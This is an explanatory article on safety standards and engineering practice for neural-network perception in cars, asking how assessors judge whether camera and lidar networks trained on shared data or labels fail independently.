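ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, from the report. Unlike a technical report, it can contain requirements. In the proposal for TS 22440, BSI explains that existing cross-industry safety standards don't comprehensively address AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it hard for industries to adopt AI.

The specification has three parts. Part 1 sets requirements, which developers would apply alongside existing functional safety standards. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, lists Part 1's subjects, including risk factors, methods and architectures. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance on the same subjects, and Part 3 gives examples.

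The comment period on a committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on April 11, 2026. The text can still change considerably after that stage. The published scopes do not mention shared training data or base models, but they are too short to show what the requirements will be.

### Common mode analysis in aviation

Aircraft engineers check independence at particular points in a fault tree. ARP4761A, the 2023 edition of SAE's safety assessment guidelines for civil aircraft, describes three analyses of common causes. Particular risks analysis covers events such as a bird strike or a burst tyre. Zonal safety analysis examines whether equipment in one part of the aircraft could damage or disturb other equipment nearby. Common mode analysis covers causes such as a mistake in a shared specification, a manufacturing error or a faulty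 calibration procedure.

In a common mode analysis, engineers find the AND gates where the safety argument needs the events below to be independent. They use a checklist to look for causes that could produce every event below a gate. For each cause, they either show that the design deals with it acceptably or change the design. In the braking system, one gate would join "camera network misses the person" and "lidar network misses the person", and the labelling rules would count as a shared specification.

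A companion SAE guideline, ARP4754B, distinguishes two kinds of independence in development. Functional independence means two functions have different requirements, which protects against a mistake in one set of requirements. Item development independence means engineers develop two pieces of hardware or software differently, which protects against a mistake in building them. The separate teams gave the camera and lidar networks some item development independence. But both networks learned the same definition of a person from the labelling rules, so they had little functional independence.

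Aviation, much like ASIL decomposition, gives credit for independence in whole levels. Development assurance levels run from A, the strictest, to E. If a catastrophe requires two independent functions to fail, designers may develop both to level B, or one to level A and the other to no lower than level C. The car industry's split of ASIL D into D and QM has no such minimum for the second component. Neither scheme adjusts the credit for how often two components actually fail together.

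SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a separate standard, ARP6983/ED-324, on the process for developing and approving aviation products that use machine learning. It was still a draft in 2025. Engineers can already add training data to the checklist for a common mode analysis, but they would still have to decide how different two data sets need to be.

A handbook by ECSS (2024), the European body for space standards, includes a taxonomy of machine-learning failure modes and an example of a failure modes and effects analysis. Engineers could use these to list what can go wrong with each network, but they would still need to compare the lists to find joint failures.

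### Trying the nuclear diversity categories on the braking system

Nuclear engineers describe diversity in more detail. Oak Ridge National Laboratory prepared NUREG/CR-7007 for the NRC in 2010 to help designers of digital protection systems decide how much diversity they need. It sorts differences between systems into seven categories, which the table applies to the camera and lidar networks.

| Category | What can differ | Camera and lidar networks | Use for learned components |
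|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The basic technology or approach | Both are neural networks. | It carries over. A simple lidar program would differ more than a second network. |
| Equipment manufacturer | The company that makes the equipment | The suppliers may differ. | It is weak evidence, because suppliers may use the same public data. |
| Logic processing equipment | The processors and how they connect | The chips may differ. | It protects against chip faults but not against learned mistakes. |
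| Function | How each system achieves safety | Both find road users so that the car can brake. | It carries over well. One network could look for clear road instead of people. |
| Life cycle | The people who design and test the systems | The teams differ, but the labelling rules don't. | It needs to include annotators and labelling tools. |
| Signal | What the sensors measure and how | One uses images and the other uses distances. | It carries over, but it doesn't correct shared labels. |
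| Logic | The algorithms and program structure | The weights differ, but the recorded drives don't. | It needs to include training data and base models. |

Signal diversity is the main strength of this pair. The camera network and the monitor would do worse, because both use the camera image and came from the same base model. Functional diversity could improve either pair. A network that detects clear road might not mark the area around a half-hidden child as clear, even if it couldn't identify her. This would work only if its training labels didn't also mark such areas as clear.

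NUREG/CR-7007 includes a scoring method that weights the differences in each category and adds them up. The total compares a design's diversity with established practice in nuclear protection systems, so the weights have no clear meaning for two neural networks. The total is also not a probability of joint failure.

A high total score can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose a simplified scheme gives one point for each of the seven categories, and two networks earn full points in every category except logic. They score six out of seven, or 86%, even though both learned from the same wrong labels and will miss the same child. An eighth category for training data, labels and base models would make the weakness visible, but the total would still be high, so the scheme would also need a minimum score for that category.

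The University of York's guidance on autonomous systems, *Mitigating potential deviations*, explains that the benefit of diversity depends mainly on how correlated the components' failures are. Points awarded for using different designs give at best an indirect estimate of that correlation. They are still useful early in a project, when engineers have to choose between designs and have no networks to test. Once the networks exist, testing them together gives better evidence.

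### What an assessor could accept

An assessor couldn't accept ASIL decomposition between the two networks for a requirement to detect every person in the road, because neither can meet that requirement alone.

Decomposition is more realistic when a simple component can meet the requirement. Suppose the hazard is that the emergency brake stops the car without reason, and this hazard is rated ASIL D. A conventional program could limit how hard and how long the networks can make the car brake. If that is enough to prevent the hazard, engineers could develop the limiter to ASIL D and the networks to QM for this requirement. An assessor would check that the networks can't interfere with the limiter and that the two have no common cause of failure, such as a faulty speed sensor they both use. The networks' training data would matter much less, because the limiter wasn't trained on it. The limiter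 addresses only unnecessary braking, so it wouldn't help the car detect a child.

Two learned channels could still earn credit towards a performance target under ISO 21448. An assessor could reasonably ask for four kinds of evidence:

- a provenance record that someone outside both teams has checked against the actual files
- joint tests on scenes that a third team has labelled under its own rules
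- separate results for difficult conditions, such as dusk or partly hidden people
- new joint tests whenever either team retrains its network

The assessor could then limit the credit to what the tests support. Suppose the camera network misses 300 people in the tests, and the lidar network also misses 20 of them. If the test cases are independent and representative, engineers can be 95% confident that the lidar network misses fewer than 10% of the people the camera network misses. If the camera network misses one person in 1,000, the assessor could accept a joint miss rate of one in 10,000, whereas assuming that the networks fail independently might have given one in a million.

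At one miss per 1,000 encounters, collecting 300 misses would take about 300,000 encounters, which is demanding but far more practical than testing directly for one joint miss in a million. But Part 9 sets no threshold for this percentage, so assessors might disagree about whether 10% is sufficient independence.

### Finding out what suppliers' models share

Suppliers often develop components without knowing which car will use them. ISO 26262 allows for this with the "safety element out of context". *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) explains that engineers can analyse such an element separately from its use. This works for many properties, but independence depends on what the component is paired with, so a supplier can't show that its camera network is independent of a lidar network it has never seen.

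The car maker therefore has to collect information from both suppliers. Part 8 of ISO 26262 already requires a development interface agreement, in which a customer and supplier set out who does which safety work and what information they exchange. The car maker could use this agreement to ask for the name and version of the base model, the sources of the training data, the labelling rules and the tools that produced the labels. It could also require notice before a supplier changes any of them. This information could be recorded in a format such as SPDX 3.0, an open standard for listing what a software product contains, which has fields for AI models and data sets.

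Suppliers may refuse or be unable to disclose their training data, because it is a trade secret or because they don't know what their own base model was trained on. The EU AI Act helps car makers somewhat by requiring providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. But a summary doesn't identify every image, and the requirement doesn't cover the many specialised perception models that aren't general-purpose.

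An independent assessor could measure how much two suppliers' data sets overlap without revealing either supplier's data to the other. Each supplier would calculate a short digital fingerprint for every image and send the assessor only the fingerprints. If each set has a million images and 300,000 fingerprints match, the overlap is 30%. An ordinary fingerprint changes completely when one pixel changes, so the suppliers would need a type that still matches for nearly identical images. Even if the overlap is low, both data sets could lack the same kinds of images.

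The assessor could also compare the two networks' weights. Fine-tuned versions of one base model often remain close to the original, so a strong similarity would reveal a common origin that neither supplier had mentioned. This comparison is less useful when the architectures differ or when one model was trained on another's outputs. If the suppliers disclose nothing, the car maker can still run both networks on the same scenes and count joint failures, but it wouldn't know which supplier should change what to prevent them.

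### New requirements or stricter use of existing ones

The case for new requirements is that engineers can follow the current documents carefully and still overlook shared training data. A team can complete the Annex C checklist without asking who labelled the images, and two teams can meet their PAS 8800 targets without testing their networks together. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* concludes that existing standards don't fully cover the limitations of neural networks because they are so varied. A common rule would also make disclosure easier to obtain, since a supplier that can refuse one car maker's request would find it much harder to refuse if every car maker had to ask.

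The case for applying existing requirements more strictly is that their principles already cover the problem. Shared labelling rules are a form of systematic coupling, and PAS 8800 already requires an argument that safety measures are effective. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 states that machine learning doesn't change the architectural principles for safe systems, although it makes the systems' reliability harder to define and guarantee. The nuclear industry offers a precedent. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), recommends building rules for AI on ONR's existing safety assessment principles.

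Detailed new rules could also encourage the wrong design choices. If a standard required two channels to have different base models, a car maker could comply by choosing two models trained on the same images. For a related reason, ISO says it left detailed product and process requirements out of PAS 8800 because AI has too many applications in cars and the technology changes too quickly.

Much of this dispute depends on whether engineers lack rules or lack evidence. A strict assessor can already reject an unsupported claim that two networks are independent. Only experiments can establish how many joint failures a second base model prevents, so a new rule wouldn't give the assessor that number.

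Even strict assessment can't produce information that a supplier has no duty to disclose. A narrow requirement for suppliers to name their base models, data sources and labelling tools would address this without dictating a design. ISO could also add these items to the examples in Annex C. Engineers can propose both changes during the public comment period on the new Part 9.
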